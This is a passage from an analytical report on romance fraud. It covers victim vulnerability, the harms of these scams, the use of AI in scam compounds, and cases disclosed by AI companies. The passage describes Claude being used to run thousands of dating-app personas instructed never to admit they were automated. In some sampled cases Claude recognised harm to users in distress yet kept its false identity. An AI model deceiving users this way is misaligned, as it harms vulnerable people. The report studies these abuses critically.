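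In *Does age matter?*, Cross and Holt (2025) used 2,686 complaints to Scamwatch in Australia to study romance fraud. People aged 65 and over were no more likely than others to have lost money, and they were less likely to have lost personal information. Everyone in the data had dealt with a scammer, so age differences in contact with scammers affect the results less than they would in a general survey. But the finding on money could be misleading if older people are more likely to report scams that cost them nothing.

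Two broader studies also found little difference by age or other demographic characteristics. National Seniors Australia's *Older Australians' experiences of online scams* (2025), based on a survey of about 4,800 people aged 50 and over, found that age was not a significant factor in being scammed. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* found no significant difference on any demographic measure between 51 older people who had experienced fraud and 100 who had not.

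American complaint data show that older victims lose more on average. Cole likewise found a correlation of 0.58 between age and the amount lost. Everyone in her sample had paid something, so this correlation is not evidence about who is likely to pay. The simplest explanation for the findings is that older people pay about as often as others but have more savings to lose.

#### Cognitive decline, disability and bereavement

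The evidence on cognitive decline comes mostly from other kinds of fraud. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* reports a link between the two in older Japanese adults, but it uses a vulnerability scale rather than a record of actual losses. Scores on such a scale can differ considerably from actual victimization. Men scored as more vulnerable, while Japanese police figures show that women make up 65.3% of fraud and scam victims over 65. Men may report fraud less often, or women may answer the phone more because more of them are at home during the day.

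In the British survey, 10.2% of people with a condition affecting memory, learning or concentration had experienced cybercrime, compared with 7.3% of everyone. Adjusting for other factors, including general health, almost eliminated the difference (odds ratio 1.05). Physical conditions were more clearly associated with victimisation (odds ratio 1.35). The survey covers only private households, so it misses people in care homes, many of whom have more serious cognitive problems.

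*Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* examines romantic scams through interviews with clinicians and service providers. They described scammers who flattered clients, promised them a future together and invented a shared history of trauma. One therapist admitted finding the messages convincing too. The interviews show how scammers can exploit people with brain injuries, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot establish how much an injury raises the risk.

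The evidence that bereavement increases vulnerability to romance fraud is even thinner. Havers and colleagues cite Cassandra Cross's theory that isolation after a death could make older people more inclined to engage with fraudsters, but their survey data do not test it. Individual cases are consistent with the theory. In an essay published by AARP, the child of a 68-year-old widower describes how relatives ran a background check on his new girlfriend and urged him to stop seeing her. He told them he had ended the relationship, but nine years later they discovered that he had not. One case cannot establish that bereavement raises the risk, though it illustrates how a relative's warning can lead someone to hide a relationship.

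#### Earlier victimisation

Earlier victimisation has stronger statistical support as a sign of vulnerability. Of the 2,564 cybercrime victims in the British survey, 455 (18%) had more than one incident within 12 months. If incidents happened at random, only about 4% of victims would have had more than one. Some people must have been at much higher risk than others, although the incidents could be of different types, and one hacked account might lead to several.

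Some people may be defrauded repeatedly because they are consistently more exposed or more trusting, or because the first fraud makes another more likely, for instance when offenders pass on the victim's details. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Age may also play a part. Among victims aged 75 and over, 23% had experienced repeat incidents, but the difference between them and the youngest group was not statistically significant after adjustment.

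### Harms beyond the money

Losing money makes the experience worse, but people who lose nothing can also suffer badly. Buchanan and Whitty asked 470 victims from their two samples to rate their distress on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had lost money averaged 5.7, and 40% of them chose the highest rating, "very distressed over a long period". Those who had lost nothing averaged 3.6, but their ratings also covered the full scale. Victims who lost more tended to be more distressed (the rank correlation was about 0.4), but the amount lost explained only part of their distress.

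The people who lost no money are especially useful for studying who the fraud hurts most, because differences in their distress cannot be due to financial loss. In this group, lonelier people reported more distress (a correlation of 0.22), as did people who scored higher on neuroticism, and women reported more than men. Loneliness may therefore matter more for how much the fraud hurts than for whether someone pays. But distress can also make people feel lonelier, and loneliness was not linked to distress among people who had lost money.

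Cross, writing for Queensland University of Technology, describes a "double hit", in which victims grieve for the relationship as well as the money. According to *Romance Scams*, most victims in one interview study found the end of the relationship more upsetting than the financial loss. Most also struggled to separate the criminal from the persona, even after learning the truth. The grief is unusual because the person they miss never existed, though the photographs may show a real person. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) describes a man whose photographs scammers used in hundreds of fake profiles over more than eight years, and some of the victims came looking for him.

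Shame makes it harder to get help. In AARP's survey, 60% of respondents thought victims were naive or too trusting, while 62% regarded them as targets of crime. Respondents said that more than half of the losses they knew about had never been reported. Some older people also stay quiet because they fear that relatives will take over their finances if they admit they were defrauded. A review that Havers and colleagues draw on lists this fear of losing independence among the main risk factors for older victims.

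*The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* also summarises research documenting depression, anxiety, symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts after scams. The Norwegian review adds that some romance fraud victims have attempted suicide. Neither gives a rate, and the people who talk to researchers or support groups may be more distressed than most victims, so nobody can yet say how common suicide risk is among victims. The evidence is still enough to justify asking about suicide when a victim seeks help.

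The fraud can also resume after the victim has discovered it. Some offenders run recovery scams, like the fake police officer in Whitty's research. Buchanan and Whitty describe offenders who confess to the scam and then claim to have fallen in love for real. Discovering the original deception does not necessarily protect victims from either approach, because the confession appeals to their attachment and the recovery offer to their wish to undo the loss. Support groups may help victims through this period. A 2019 study by Cross, described in the Norwegian review, found strong benefits but also tension between members with different expectations of the group.

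### Jean Booth and the limits of warnings

*'I want to cry, I want to vomit'* (Fortune, 2026), by Juliet Linderman of the Associated Press, describes a woman who kept paying after she had largely understood the fraud. Jean Booth was 43 and newly divorced after a 24-year relationship when "Donnie", supposedly a paratrooper, wrote to her on the dating site Match in January 2025. She had moved from Nevada to Maryland for a government job and then lost it in the federal cuts. They exchanged 10,449 messages over 237 days, about 44 a day. She lost $90,000 without ever meeting him or speaking to him on the phone.

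In August, Booth travelled to Virginia because Donnie had said he would arrive at the airport there. She told herself she would cut him off if she did not hear from him by the end of lunch. Hours later he wrote that he couldn't get a ticket, that he was in danger and that he needed money. By then everyone in her life had been warning her for months. In the back of her mind she knew that he did not exist, and she also knew that she would send the money. She thought about suicide that evening as she sat in a car park.

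Booth already suspected that Donnie was fake, so another warning would have told her little. It would not have given her a partner, a job or a way to recover the money, and fully believing it would have meant giving up the future she had imagined with him. Ally Armeson, who runs the support organisation FightCybercrime.org and has worked with 880 victims, compares the situation to a prison in the desert, where victims can see the bars but what lies outside seems worse. The Associated Press' *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway* quotes the psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad, who regards social connection as a biological need that people may try to meet in unhealthy ways when they lack it.

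Whitty's interviewee with two false partners did not recognise the more patient one as a fraudster, whereas Booth partly recognised the fraud and still could not leave. Cross (2023), in *I knew it was a scam*, examined 1,015 Australian reports and identified five kinds of trigger that made people realise they were dealing with a fraudster. Such triggers could help someone like Whitty's interviewee, but someone like Booth might be helped more by a delay on the payment or regular contact with a person they trust than by another explanation of how scams work.

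One case cannot show how often warnings fail in this way; that would require trials. Booth's case was also unusual enough to attract a reporter. But her divorce, move and job loss all came shortly before or around the time of Donnie's first message, and the trait surveys largely miss such events. A personality questionnaire would not have recorded any of them. *Mental States*, based on interviews with 18 victims of various scams, distinguishes what people bring to a fraud, such as their personality and experience, from the biases and emotional states that fraudsters reinforce during it. If those states matter as much as the interviews suggest, someone who resists a scam one year could lose money to one the next.

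### Does "vulnerable" blame the victim?

Calling people vulnerable can imply that the fraud happened because something was wrong with them. It can also make other people feel safe and become less careful, because they may picture a typical victim as old, lonely and confused, not as a 43-year-old grants administrator. The research gives these objections considerable support. Most measured traits did not predict victimhood, idealisation predicted it only weakly, and a clinician who knew about scams still found the messages persuasive.

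Sorell and Whitty, in *Online romance scams and victimhood*, ask whether victims ever share responsibility for their losses. They consider people who keep paying after many failed meetings, people who fall for more than one scam, and people who pay after the authorities have told them about the fraud. Booth resembles the first group. The Norwegian review's comparison with partner violence suggests one answer. People often return to abusive partners after friends have warned them, partly because of isolation and control. Treating the return as proof of shared guilt would ignore the abuser's role in it. Tove, a Norwegian woman described in the review, took out a loan and sold her car for a man she had met online. She later described the experience as psychological abuse.

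Dropping the word "vulnerable" altogether would also have drawbacks, because people with brain injuries may need different help from other victims, and support services have to be able to identify them. Buchanan and Whitty suggest that there may be grounds for police to treat romance fraud victims as vulnerable or intimidated witnesses, as they do victims of domestic violence. Here the label would entitle people to better treatment without suggesting that they caused the crime. It is much easier to defend when it refers to a specific circumstance or need, such as a memory problem or a recent suicide attempt, than when it describes the kind of person who falls for scams. Buchanan and Whitty similarly favour general prevention measures over ones aimed at a particular type of person.

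### Samples, timing and AI

Nearly all of these findings come from people who chose to take part. For Buchanan and Whitty's survey, a dating company emailed more than 250,000 members, and 853 (about 0.3%) completed it. The researchers saw no reason to think that victims were more or less likely to respond, because the invitation described a general survey about online dating. As in other research on victims, people who still believed in the relationship were hard to count. Respondents could say that others thought they were being scammed but that they disagreed, and only five of the dating company's members did.

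Timing is an equally serious problem, because researchers measured traits after the fraud. Buchanan and Whitty argue that the fraud probably did not change victims' romantic beliefs, since those who lost more or felt more distress did not score differently. This argument is reasonable for romantic beliefs, but it does not extend to loneliness or neuroticism, which a devastating loss could plausibly increase. A better study would question people when they join a dating site and then follow them. It would have to be large, because only about 2.4% of the daters had ever lost money to a romance scam. Even if the same share lost money during the study, researchers would need more than 8,000 participants to observe 200 victims.

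Comparing victims with non-victims doesn't separate who gets contacted from who gets persuaded, because some non-victims never heard from a scammer. Experiments can avoid this problem by sending messages to every participant, as researchers did in a phishing trial with older volunteers, though an email is very different from the months of intimate conversation in a romance scam.

The data are old, which limits their relevance to AI. Buchanan and Whitty collected their answers in 2011, the British survey dates from 2019–20, and the reports in Cross's study of triggers are from 2018–19. The victims in all three were almost certainly dealing with human writers, so the findings may no longer hold if models have made offenders less selective.

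Recent surveys have begun to include questions about AI, but like the crime reports, they rely on victims to recognise it. Bolivar's *Older Australians face rising scam losses as AI fuels fraud* reports that 25% of more than 1,200 Australians aged 50 and over said in September 2025 that they had experienced an AI-related scam, most often a phishing email or message.

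## What scam workers, leaked records and criminal forums show about AI use

Victims can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, but the senders know. Researchers and reporters have asked senders about AI, examined records and software from scam compounds, and searched cybercriminal forums. Workers in the compounds describe using a model every day, while the forums contain little sign that AI has transformed cybercrime. These findings mostly concern different offenders, so they conflict less than they seem to.

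### What insiders told interviewers

The largest of these inquiries is by Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. They found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, and most of those were trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, the interviewers took notes instead of recording. Two researchers independently sorted some of the interviews into themes and largely agreed (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement shows that they classified the notes consistently, but it can't confirm what the interviewees said.

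The researchers added questions about AI only in late 2024, so their evidence on it comes from 34 of the 145 insiders. All 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT. Thirty said workers were told to connect through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Managers also told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

Most of the work was copying and pasting. Workers gave the model a rough draft to polish, had it translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Cantonese, or pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply. Gressel and colleagues call these uses "routine", meaning that at least 75% of the 34 interviewees described them. A routine tool may still play no part in most conversations. Face-swapping software for video calls, for example, counts as routine although such calls are rare.

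Fewer than 35% described attempts to automate more of the work. In these pilots, models varied the wording of "wrong number" messages, managers handed out collections of successful prompts, and single workers used generated replies to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model running an entire fraud or the whole of the Line, the long trust-building stage. Over the last year of interviews, however, the researchers saw more automation in the Hook and the early part of the Line. Senior staff kept the Sinker for themselves, because a mistake there could waste weeks of grooming. Insiders said the main obstacle to further automation was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

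Two other sources support the basic account. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes a Kenyan forced worker named Okindo, whose compound targeted American estate agents. He said many of his co-workers used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages about fake cryptocurrency investments. Reuters could not verify every detail, but his story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced workers. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), whose evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and generate short messages.

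All 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT, so the tool was probably not uncommon in these operations. In a random sample, that result would imply that more than 90% of workers used it. But these insiders were referred by a charity, and people from the same compound would tend to give the same answer.

The interviews are much weaker evidence that full automation had not happened. If an operation had replaced its chat workers with AI agents, it would have no trafficked chat workers who could escape and describe it. The senior interviewees might have heard of such an operation, but there were far fewer of them. The interviews also ended in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

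Daily use also does not show that ChatGPT makes the fraud more successful, because none of the interviews compared how much a worker or team brought in before and after adopting it. Workers might use it every day because it saves effort, because managers require it, or because it makes victims more likely to pay. Only the last reason would mean that it makes the fraud more persuasive.

### Where the 87% figure comes from

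Gressel and colleagues write in the same paper's abstract that 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks "readily susceptible to automation". That figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They reconstructed its structure from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by human resources staff. About 260 people worked on the Hook and the Line, and the remaining 40 or so handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. They identified more than 500 suspected sites across four countries, and the others may divide their staff differently.

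The 87% figure is also a share of staff, not of cost, so removing the chat workers could save much less than 87% of the division's spending. If, hypothetically, each of the senior people cost ten times as much as a chat worker, the chat workers would account for only 40% of staff costs, and for less of total costs once rent, equipment and payments for protection were included.

The first two stages also involve work other than writing. The figure is decent evidence that one large operation assigned most of its workers to the stages where most of the conversation takes place, but it doesn't show how many of them a model could replace.

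### One worker's records from Tai Chang

The Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), a joint investigation with the television series Frontline, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker from southern India who took records out of a compound in Myanmar. He posed online as "Ella", a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love. He said that on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at the same time, using dozens of profiles. His records indicate that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

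Koorimannil can have had very little contact with most of the 50,000 people the Associated Press calls victims. Fifty thousand people in a month is about 1,700 a day, so even if he had worked 16 hours every day, he would have had around 35 seconds for each person. Most probably received one or two messages, perhaps sent in bulk, and never entered a relationship. The published account does not include the number who replied or paid.

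The records are better evidence of how widely one worker can reach. Koorimannil spoke to reporters in Malayalam, but his contacts included a pastry chef in Turkey, an engineer in Russia, a building painter in Germany and a port officer in Argentina. One person could not have written to all of them without translation software. Large language models may have made the translations more natural, but machine translation was available long before ChatGPT, so it is unclear from the records how much of this reach was new.

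The contacts also offer some evidence on whether offenders have become less selective. They included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a security guard in Poland and a student in Indonesia, none of whom sounds wealthy. But the Associated Press chose these examples from a list of 50,000, and offenders screen people only after first contact. Records of whom Koorimannil kept talking to after the first few days would be much more informative.

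The four-day deadline is much shorter than the weeks or months that Gressel and colleagues describe for the Line. Koorimannil's compound may have worked faster, or he may have handled only the opening part before passing people on. The offenders Whitty studied also declared their love quickly, years before scammers had chatbots.

His story is part of a larger collection of evidence. Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* lists tens of thousands of leaked files, as well as interviews with three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries and with 58 victims. It explains in some detail how reporters analysed internet connections from the compounds, but not how they counted the people in Koorimannil's records. The figure of 50,000 is therefore best treated as a rough measure of contacts by one worker, not as a typical workload.

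### The software behind the chats

Koorimannil used a program called KT, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026). In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined KT and one other set of tools for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that worked with the Associated Press on the investigation. After scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines identified the tools in interviews, Di Girolamo studied the vendors' websites and advertisements and, where possible, the programs' code.

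KT lets a worker use accounts on 14 social media and messaging platforms from one program. It translates messages in more than 100 languages through ChatGPT and three dedicated translation services. It contains four chatbots, one of which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to help the worker play a role. The worker can give this chatbot information about a profession, which it stores and uses to suggest suitable replies.

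Chatbots could widen the choice of personas. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about posing as a successful woman in the beauty industry, partly because most men would not ask for many details about it. With a chatbot supplying the details, a worker with little schooling could more safely claim to be an engineer or a surgeon. Di Girolamo suggests this kind of use, though the report has no chats in which a worker did it.

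The other set of tools came from a vendor called 007TG. One program, SCRM Champion, brings together conversations from 15 platforms and uses OpenAI's models to reply automatically and suggest follow-ups. The vendor intended it to let workers check whether a colleague had already spoken to a target, and advertised automatic transfers of targets between workers. These features suit an operation in which one group grooms targets and another takes their money, though legitimate sales teams use software in the same way. A second program, CloudSeven, monitors employees' computers and reports on their behaviour to managers.

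The interviews and the software overlap considerably, as the table shows.

| Task | Insider interviews, 2024–25 | Features of the scam software |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Routine | More than 100 languages in KT |
| Drafting replies | Routine, by copying and pasting | Suggested and automatic replies inside the chat program |
| Opening messages | Pilots that generate different wordings | Bulk messaging in other 007TG products |
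| Many chats at once | Pilots with generated replies | 14 or 15 platforms in one program |
| Playing a persona | Scripts and training, with ChatGPT for style | Role-play chatbot that remembers a profession |
| Passing a target on | Workers hand over to senior staff | Shared records and automatic transfers |
| Supervising workers | Quotas, threats and violence | Screen monitoring and AI-written reports |

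A feature in a program is weaker evidence of AI use than a worker's account of using that feature. Di Girolamo could inspect only part of the code for KT and CloudSeven. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, so much of what he reports about it comes from its published technical specifications, a 2024 job posting for an engineer to build it, and its advertising, which may be exaggerated. CloudSeven's code supports more than 20 models and model services, including several Chinese ones, but the interviewees said their managers had banned Chinese models. The models a customer could connect to may be quite different from those scammers used.

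The programs remove some of the copying and pasting that the interviewees described. A worker who can generate a reply inside the chat window can presumably answer more people than one who has to switch between programs and turn on a private network. The programs also make it easier to change models. If one company closed a customer's account, CloudSeven could send the same request to another company.

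Payment records show that scammers bought at least some of this software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency wallets linked 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. Nobody has established how much of that money the software helped bring in. Richer criminal groups can afford more software, so a link between purchases and income would not by itself show that the software raised income. 007TG closed in December 2025 after announcing that hackers had compromised its servers.

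### What cybercriminals say on forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion about AI and cybercrime in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels spanning more than 15 years. This let them compare generative AI with earlier waves of automation, which isn't possible with interviews that only began to cover AI in late 2024.

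The study's title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person could buy a package that automates the work of a whole criminal gang. In "Vibercrime", chatbots help people write code and make it easier to start in cybercrime, but the business stays much the same. The researchers found less change than the first future describes and, in some ways, less than the second. Skilled offenders used AI to check errors and look up routine code, while beginners got little from it. Most people who adopted AI chose ordinary commercial products rather than special criminal models, and the researchers think providers' safeguards have helped to limit new harms.

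Their explanation draws on research into how businesses adopt technology. To be worth adopting, a new tool has to remove an obstacle for offenders, and in much of cybercrime lack of skill was no longer the main one. Beginners could already buy or copy finished tools, and many preferred learning from other people because they wanted to belong to the community. Criminal businesses also have no outside investors to pay for long experiments. The harder problems are often dull, such as administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out. Even a useful tool may eventually bring diminishing returns as more offenders compete for the same opportunities.

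This reasoning applies less well to romance fraud than to hacking. Offenders can use the same malicious code on thousands of computers, so one skilled programmer can supply many others. A ready-made romance script works only until the victim asks about something it doesn't cover. Someone then has to write a new reply, which takes a lot of labour across thousands of messages. A model could reduce that labour even if it does little for someone who already has working code.

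Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has not transformed cybercrime, but this is compatible with considerable use in romance fraud. They find that AI has had its main impact in areas that were already highly automated, including social media bots, the manipulation of search results and "some forms of romance scam". They also report that offenders use it to produce approach emails and other social frauds.

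The study's point about diminishing returns is still a reason to doubt the more dramatic predictions, since people who get a "wrong number" message every week will probably learn to ignore them.

### Why the findings differ

Hughes and colleagues explicitly exclude serious organised crime groups, which run the compounds that Gressel and colleagues and the Associated Press investigated. A compound can train hundreds of workers to use the same tool and employ specialists to build new ones, while a small offender has to work out alone whether a tool is worth using. Large groups would therefore probably adopt AI sooner than small offenders, even if both had access to the same models.

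The difference also comes partly from how researchers reached people. A worker in a compound has a supervisor, a playbook and weeks of training, so he has little reason to ask a forum how to write to a victim. Forum users choose what to tell other criminals. Some boast or advertise, while others keep a profitable method to themselves. The interviews avoid that problem but rely on people who got out of the compounds and felt safe enough to talk. Some may also have had reasons to play down how much of the deception was their own work.

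Timing is harder to assess. The interviews about AI date from late 2024 and 2025, Di Girolamo's analysis ran until about the end of 2025, and the forum archive goes back more than 15 years. Koorimannil's 100 simultaneous chats may reflect a harsher workplace, not a later stage of automation than the pilots that Gressel and colleagues described. The Associated Press has not disclosed when he worked at Tai Chang, and chat workers in other compounds already managed dozens of conversations at once.

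The interviewers asked whether workers used AI, whereas the forum researchers examined whether it had changed how criminals organise their businesses. Both studies' findings are consistent with a limited change in which offenders add ordinary commercial models to existing operations. Workers in the compounds still follow playbooks, meet quotas and pass victims to senior staff.

There is strong evidence that large compounds use AI daily, but much less that AI has made them more successful. Neither group of studies provides much information about people who commit romance fraud alone or in small groups and invent emergencies instead of investments. They probably don't appear in interviews about compounds, and they may have little interest in hacking forums. A good model could help them more than it helps a large operation, since they have no colleagues to translate or take over at night, but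 this is a guess.

### What automation could mean for trafficked workers

Compounds will probably need fewer trafficked workers as models take over the writing. Gressel and colleagues think police pressure will also push operators to replace workers with models, which don't need dormitories that police can raid. If this happens, fewer people may end up in forced labour even while the number of fraud victims rises.

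AI could also increase demand for scam workers for some time, because each worker may become more profitable if they can handle more conversations. Di Girolamo argues that translation now lets compounds recruit people regardless of which languages they speak. Koorimannil's work is an example, and it suggests that traffickers could recruit in countries where few residents speak the scam victims' languages.

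There is little sign so far that compounds are emptying. The Associated Press reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025, though some may house people who moved from older sites, so the workforce may not have grown. Security specialists told the AP they feared that scams run entirely by AI agents would soon be common, which implies that they were not yet common in June 2026. OpenAI has described users who wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, Cambodia, and kept records of workers' debts and fines.

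The more immediate effect on workers already inside may be closer supervision. Chinese-speaking managers can translate the chat logs in KT, and CloudSeven can take random screenshots of workers' computers. SCRM Champion is advertised as analysing how targets' emotions change during a conversation, which Di Girolamo thinks could help managers judge whether a worker is meeting quotas. It would now be much riskier for a worker to warn a victim in a language the manager can't read.

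Koorimannil said that his employers beat him for poor results. According to the AI Incident Database, KT supported workers' chats and monitored their performance, and he eventually paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300) for his release. His case shows that operators can combine automation with forced labour, but not that AI made the abuse worse, because compounds used quotas and violence before they had this software.

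Operators might release workers they no longer needed, demand a ransom for them, sell them to another compound or move them to work that models do badly, such as appearing on video calls. Without knowing which of these happened, researchers could not treat a fall in the number of chat workers as a reliable sign that workers were safer. They could track this by asking survivors how team sizes, quotas and punishments changed when new software arrived.

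## What AI companies have found and stopped on their own services

If an operation replaced its chat workers with a model, researchers would have no workers to interview, but the company serving the model would have the messages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar operation in April 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to write messages as most of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human.

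### The dating apps

Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 users. The studio sought users in the United States. They swiped through a feed where roughly three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. The rest were real people paid by the studio, and users had no way to tell the two apart.

These totals average at most about 94 messages per user (roughly seven a day) and 500 per persona (roughly 36 a day). Users could match with several personas, so a user with the average total who wrote to five of them would have had fewer than 20 messages with each on average. Jean Booth and her fake paratrooper exchanged about 44 messages a day for eight months. Most of the app conversations must have had far fewer messages than hers, although a small group of users could have written constantly. It is unclear whether the 2.36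 million includes the users' own messages.

Even so, the studio would have needed more than 230 people to write that much in two weeks, if each sent one message a minute for 12 hours a day, or about 10,000 messages each. That is close to the roughly 260 people who handled the Hook and the Line in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues reconstructed.

The studio still needed people for work Claude couldn't do. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) says this was mainly video calls. The workers also followed users back on social media and answered messages by choosing from three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. If the whole pool of profiles had the same three-to-one ratio as the feed, nearly 1,600 real people took part, though the apps may have shown the same workers to many users. Anthropic describes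 them as gig workers who joined by invitation and does not mention coercion.

Claude was instructed never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The software invented likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded "video" when no worker was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

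None of the compound insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had seen a model run the whole trust-building stage. On these apps, Claude held thousands of conversations without a person approving each message. But the personas did not have to lead anyone to a fake investment, and staff could step in when a user wanted proof that someone was real.

### Selling credits instead of asking for transfers

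The studio made its money by charging users to match and chat. Both used up a quota, and users bought more with in-app coins. This was paid chat with false profiles, and it is hard to defend as entertainment that users knowingly paid for, because the studio claimed that everyone on the apps was human.

The studio therefore did not depend on one large payment at the end, and nobody had to hide a bank transfer. Users who got bored and left had already paid for the messages sent, while romance-baiting offenders earn nothing from a victim who leaves before the Sinker.

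Each user probably lost much less too. Anthropic gives no prices or revenue, and some users may have paid nothing. As an illustration, if the 25,000 users had spent an average of $10 each, the studio would have taken $250,000 in the two weeks, slightly more than the combined losses of six average romance complainants in the FBI's 2025 data. Many users may never learn that they were deceived, and few people would tell the police about a $10 loss, so this kind of fraud could grow a great deal without appearing in the crime figures.

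Banks also have difficulty noticing it, because small in-app purchases look like ordinary spending. Apple and Google, whose stores distribute apps, were best placed to stop it, but the studio had worked hard to get past them. One component of the apps switched on only while a store was reviewing them. The studio varied the names inside the code of its 20-odd versions so that similarity checks would not link them. It could also use its own server to hide the browser page that sent users to outside payment companies.

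The case is therefore better evidence on whether a model can hold someone's attention than on whether it can persuade them to hand over their savings. The studio's records would help greatly with the first question, because they would show how many users began to suspect a bot and how soon. Anthropic has not published those figures.

### What Claude could tell from inside a conversation

Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. According to Anthropic, the standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the charging or the deception.

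That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Many companion apps tell a model to stay in character, and their users know they are talking to software. But instructions to never admit to being automated and to deflect requests for video calls should together raise more suspicion. In a small number of the sampled cases, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but it still replied in character.

Some of those cases involved users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Claude recognised the potential harm to such users and carried on with its false identity. This matches Anthropic's account, except that the news report implies that only a few of the sampled conversations involved a user in distress. Anthropic says that Claude's reasoning mentioned harm in few cases, including some with users in distress.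 Other users may have disclosed an illness without Claude's reasoning mentioning it. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges it sampled, so outsiders cannot estimate how often users disclosed illness or distress, or how often the reasoning mentioned harm.

Claude could have done better here without recognizing that the app was fraudulent. Even on an honest companion app, the model should put a user's safety ahead of the role-play when the user says they are in crisis. Anthropic says only that the output continued in persona, so some replies may have urged the user to get help, but even that advice would have come from a fictitious person.

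### Earlier cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

In most of the other published cases, people ran the conversation and used a model to help. In the first romance-baiting network that OpenAI described, in February 2025, Chinese-speaking operators used ChatGPT mainly to translate chats into and out of Japanese and English. They also used it to generate comments to post under strangers' social media posts, very often about golf. They usually targeted men who appeared to be over 40, many of them in medical professions. To get a reply in the persona's voice, they sometimes gave ChatGPT a detailed biography, which typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment.

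Unusually, this case includes failed attempts. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the operators to leave them alone, and some of the public comments got no response. A study of victims would seldom include people who reacted that way. Other conversations mentioned transactions worth thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot for scammers that offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Customers could use it to write compliments to targets, improve their profile pictures, or get replies suited to a particular stage of the fraud. It supported several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users. These were customers rather than victims, and some may have tried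 it once or used it for something else. Anthropic lists no victims or losses and does not say what it did about the bot.

The service matters mainly because it was also open to lone offenders, whom the evidence from compounds and hacking forums largely misses.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, most of which added AI to their existing methods. In one investment scam, a target who joined a messaging group would see half a dozen people discussing their trades, but the operators had written every message and translated the whole discussion from Chinese in one block. Romance-baiting operations could easily do the same to make a fake platform look popular.

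#### The fake dating agency

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated operation. The operators, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a supposed high-end dating and escort service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in luxury. The ads led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT wrote some of the replies and the rest were automated. Once the man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. After a final, larger payment, the operators blocked him.

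The scam was most automated at the start, while people using ChatGPT handled the payments. This fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, who heard that senior staff kept the payment stage, called the Sinker, for themselves. One user gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The operators also had ChatGPT produce daily reports listing each target and their own estimate of how much they could take from him at the end.

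The money involved is uncertain. OpenAI says the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later says that, judging by the scammers' messages, they appeared to have hundreds of targets at a time and to make thousands of dollars a day. Many targets would never have paid. If the operation took $3,000 a day from 300 victims a month, each would have lost about $300, which is small for romance fraud. OpenAI also reproduces a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah and converts this to $12,000, although it was closer to $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

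The same publication describes a recovery scam, also very likely run from Cambodia, in which operators posed as lawyers and as the FBI's complaint centre and offered to get victims' money back. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages but also to make fake bar association cards.

#### The Poipet network

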